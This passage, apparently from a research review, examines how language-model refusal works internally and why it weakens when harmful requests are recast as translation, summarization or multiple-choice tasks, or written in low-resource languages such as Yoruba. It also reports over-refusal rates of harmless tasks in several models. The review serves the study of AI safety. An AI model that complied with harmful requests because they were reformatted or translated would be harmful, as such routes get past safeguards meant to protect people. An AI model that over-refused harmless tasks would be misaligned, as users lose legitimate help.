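| Hazardous questions, multiple-choice | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| The same questions, open | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Harmful comparison prompts | about 0.34 |

In multiple-choice form, questions the model usually refused looked almost harmless on this measure. Qwen3-8B showed the same order, but the differences were small and the samples contained only 40 and 27 refused questions.

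Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing an answer letter competes with refusing. In Llama, the correct letter becomes probable between layers 15 and 18. The researchers switched off the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off randomly chosen heads in the same layers had almost no effect, so the change is specific to those ten heads. However, it is small, and refusal didn't return in Qwen3-8B.

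The order of the layers is another reason competition can't be the full explanation. The refusal signal is already weak at layer 11, before the letter becomes probable and well before the ten heads, which are in layers 24 to 31. Later layers can't affect layer 11, so the instruction must have weakened the refusal signal there in some other way.

#### Harm and refusal as separate signals

A model may recognize harm even when its refusal signal is weak. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, found that models represent harmfulness and refusal at different positions in the prompt, according to Epifantsev and colleagues. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a sharper separation in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages, where the directions for detecting harm and for refusing were nearly perpendicular at every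 layer.

Because of this separation, a model can represent a passage as harmful without starting to refuse. The separation doesn't show that this happens when a model translates. To show that, a researcher would have to find a strong harm signal and a weak refusal signal on the same translation request.

#### More than one refusal direction

Two 2026 studies found that refusal is more varied than a single direction can capture. Joad and colleagues calculated a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests involving crime or hate speech, incomplete questions, and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

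The study used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many narrow features, to compare the 11 kinds of refusal. They shared a core of features and also had specialized ones, which mostly affected how the model phrased the refusal. This helps explain why strengthening any of the directions had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. None of the 11 kinds is a task format, so the study doesn't show whether refusing to translate uses the shared core.

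Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a better-controlled comparison in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They built 213 sets of four similar prompts. In each set, the model should refuse one prompt because it can't know the answer, such as a request for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, and another for safety reasons, such as a request for a real person's private number. The other two prompts are slightly edited versions of these that the model should answer. Subtracting the activations for each edited version from those for its original leaves little besides the refusal.

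Across six models, the two refusal directions had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Son and colleagues also report that 92% to 95% of each direction's length lies along a shared direction, but this figure follows from the cosine because they define the shared direction as the one halfway between the two. Even perpendicular directions would score 71% on this measure.

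A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals from activations also detected knowledge refusals, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Two kinds of refusal can therefore have similar directions without being interchangeable. A study of formats would need to test transfer from questions to translation separately from transfer from translation to questions.

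### Refusal activity across task formats

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* comes closest to a direct comparison of formats. Maskey, Dras and Naseem compared activations in up to 12 formats, including translation, sentiment analysis, finding keywords and continuing a passage. They define over-refusal broadly, so their "over-refusal" directions largely describe what happens when a model refuses a transformation task.

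In Llama 3.1 8B, activations at layer 12 grouped mainly by task. Activations for prompts the model refused to translate were close to those for prompts it agreed to translate, and didn't cluster with those for openly harmful requests it refused. The over-refusal rate also varied with the instruction, from 36.7% for translation to 1.6% for labelling parts of speech, although the two sets of prompts differed in size (49 and 186).

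The next table shows the share of the variation among each group's directions that a single direction could capture. A high share means refusal looks similar across tasks.

| Model | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

In Llama, refusal seems to depend much more on the task when the model refuses a transformation task than when it refuses a harmful request. The average directions for these two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma. If refusing to translate uses partly separate activity in Llama, refusal learned on questions might not fully carry over to translation. These results suggest that it should carry over more easily in Gemma.

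These figures don't isolate the effect of format, because the content changes along with the task. The harmful requests come largely from a set of openly dangerous instructions, while many of the texts for translation only sound alarming, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. A classifier could distinguish the two types of refusal perfectly from the first layer, which Maskey and colleagues suspect reflects differences in vocabulary. The samples are also small, with only 28 refused translations and 20 refused sentiment requests in the original five-format set, and the study reports a single run.

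The study compared activations in finished models, not the gradients of a refusal loss, so it can't show whether a training step that teaches refusal in one format would increase refusal in another.

### Languages as a comparison

Researchers have studied how refusal transfers between languages much more thoroughly than how it transfers between formats. The two problems are similar, because most refusal training is in English while people use the models in many languages.

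In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful prompts from English into 13 other languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of them in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Yet the refusal directions for the languages were almost parallel. Strengthening the English direction in Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

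A shared refusal direction is therefore compatible with very uneven refusal. Wang and colleagues attribute the unevenness to an earlier step, separating harmful from harmless prompts, which the models did less clearly outside English. In Llama, their measure of separation (maximum 1) was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.32 for four other languages. However, it was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), although Llama complied with harmful prompts far more often in Yoruba. Weak separation may contribute to uneven refusal, but this measure doesn't predict which languages have the weakest refusal.

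Later work found limits to the universality of refusal directions. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) tested languages such as Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. If a model already refused fairly well in a language, the direction from that language worked broadly in others, but directions from languages with very weak refusal didn't work reliably in any language. Similar directions also didn't always have similar effects on behaviour. Likewise, a high cosine similarity between the refusal directions for questions and translations wouldn't prove that training on one improves refusal on the other.

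#### Training on one language or many

Refusal training in one language, or only in widely used ones, has had mixed results in other languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, ran controlled experiments with 12 European languages. Training in English alone did not make the models safe in the other languages, even for the same categories of harm, while multilingual training could improve safety without lowering general performance. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) trained models only on widely used languages. Gemma 2 9B then complied with 1.16% of harmful requests on a multilingual version of AdvBench, while Qwen3-8B complied with 5.88% on the same test and 23.39% on another, so how well refusal transferred depended on the model and the test.

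Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, compared 200 English requests with translations into up to 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 32B complied with none of the English requests and 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama 3.3 70B complied more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). Models therefore do not always refuse most in English, just as they do not always refuse most in any one task format.

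They then trained models on multilingual refusals together with similar harmless requests. Safety improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included. For Llama 3.1 8B, harmful compliance fell from 15.9% to 2.0%, while over-refusal rose only from 4.5% to 5.3%. For Olmo 3 7B, harmful compliance fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Some of that over-refusal may be reasonable, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

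These results favour the missing-format explanation, if languages are a good guide to formats. Narrow safety data left gaps, while broader data helped even in languages it didn't include. *Cross-Task Defense* found a similar benefit from its five-task mixture.

Translating a request into Yoruba, however, doesn't change what the user wants, while changing "how do I do this?" to "summarize this" does. A model may also comply in Yoruba because it understands the language too poorly to recognise the harm. That is unlikely to explain why it processes a harmful English article that it can summarize accurately. Models could therefore fail to refuse in rare languages because they don't recognise harm, and in some task formats because recognising harm doesn't lead them to refuse. Nobody has tested this contrast with the same models and passages.

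### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The unpublished experiment described earlier, in which a pre-trained model learns refusal only from questions, could test all four explanations with some additions. Researchers would train four copies of the same model, two with harmless translations in their instruction-tuning data and two without. Within each pair, one copy would learn refusal from questions alone, and the other from the same number of refusals split between questions and translations.

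Leaving out harmless translations shouldn't stop the models from translating, since FLAN learned to follow translation requests without any in its tuning data. The researchers would still have to check translation quality, because a model that can't translate may appear to refuse.

The test would use harmful and harmless passages on the same subjects, such as instructions for an attack and a news report about one. Each passage would appear in question, summary, translation and extraction tasks, with and without a request to check it first. Before refusal training, the researchers would compare the gradients of the losses for refusing harmful questions, refusing to translate harmful passages and translating harmless ones. After training, they would measure the harm signal and the refusal signal separately in each format.

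| Explanation | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Missing format | The gradients for refusing questions and refusing translations are nearly perpendicular. Models without refused translations translate harmful text whether or not they saw harmless translations. |
| Habit | The gradient for completing harmless translations opposes the one for refusing harmful translations. Leaving out harmless translations raises refusal. |
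| Unused recognition | The harm signal is as strong for translations as for questions, but the refusal signal is weak. A check raises refusal of harmful passages only. |
| Instruction over text | The refusal signal changes more with the instruction than with the passage. A check also raises refusal of harmless passages. |

The harm signal would need particular care because a classifier trained on questions about bombs may learn to detect the word "bomb" rather than harm. It would then flag a harmless news article that contains the word. Testing the classifier on the harmless passages would reveal this error.
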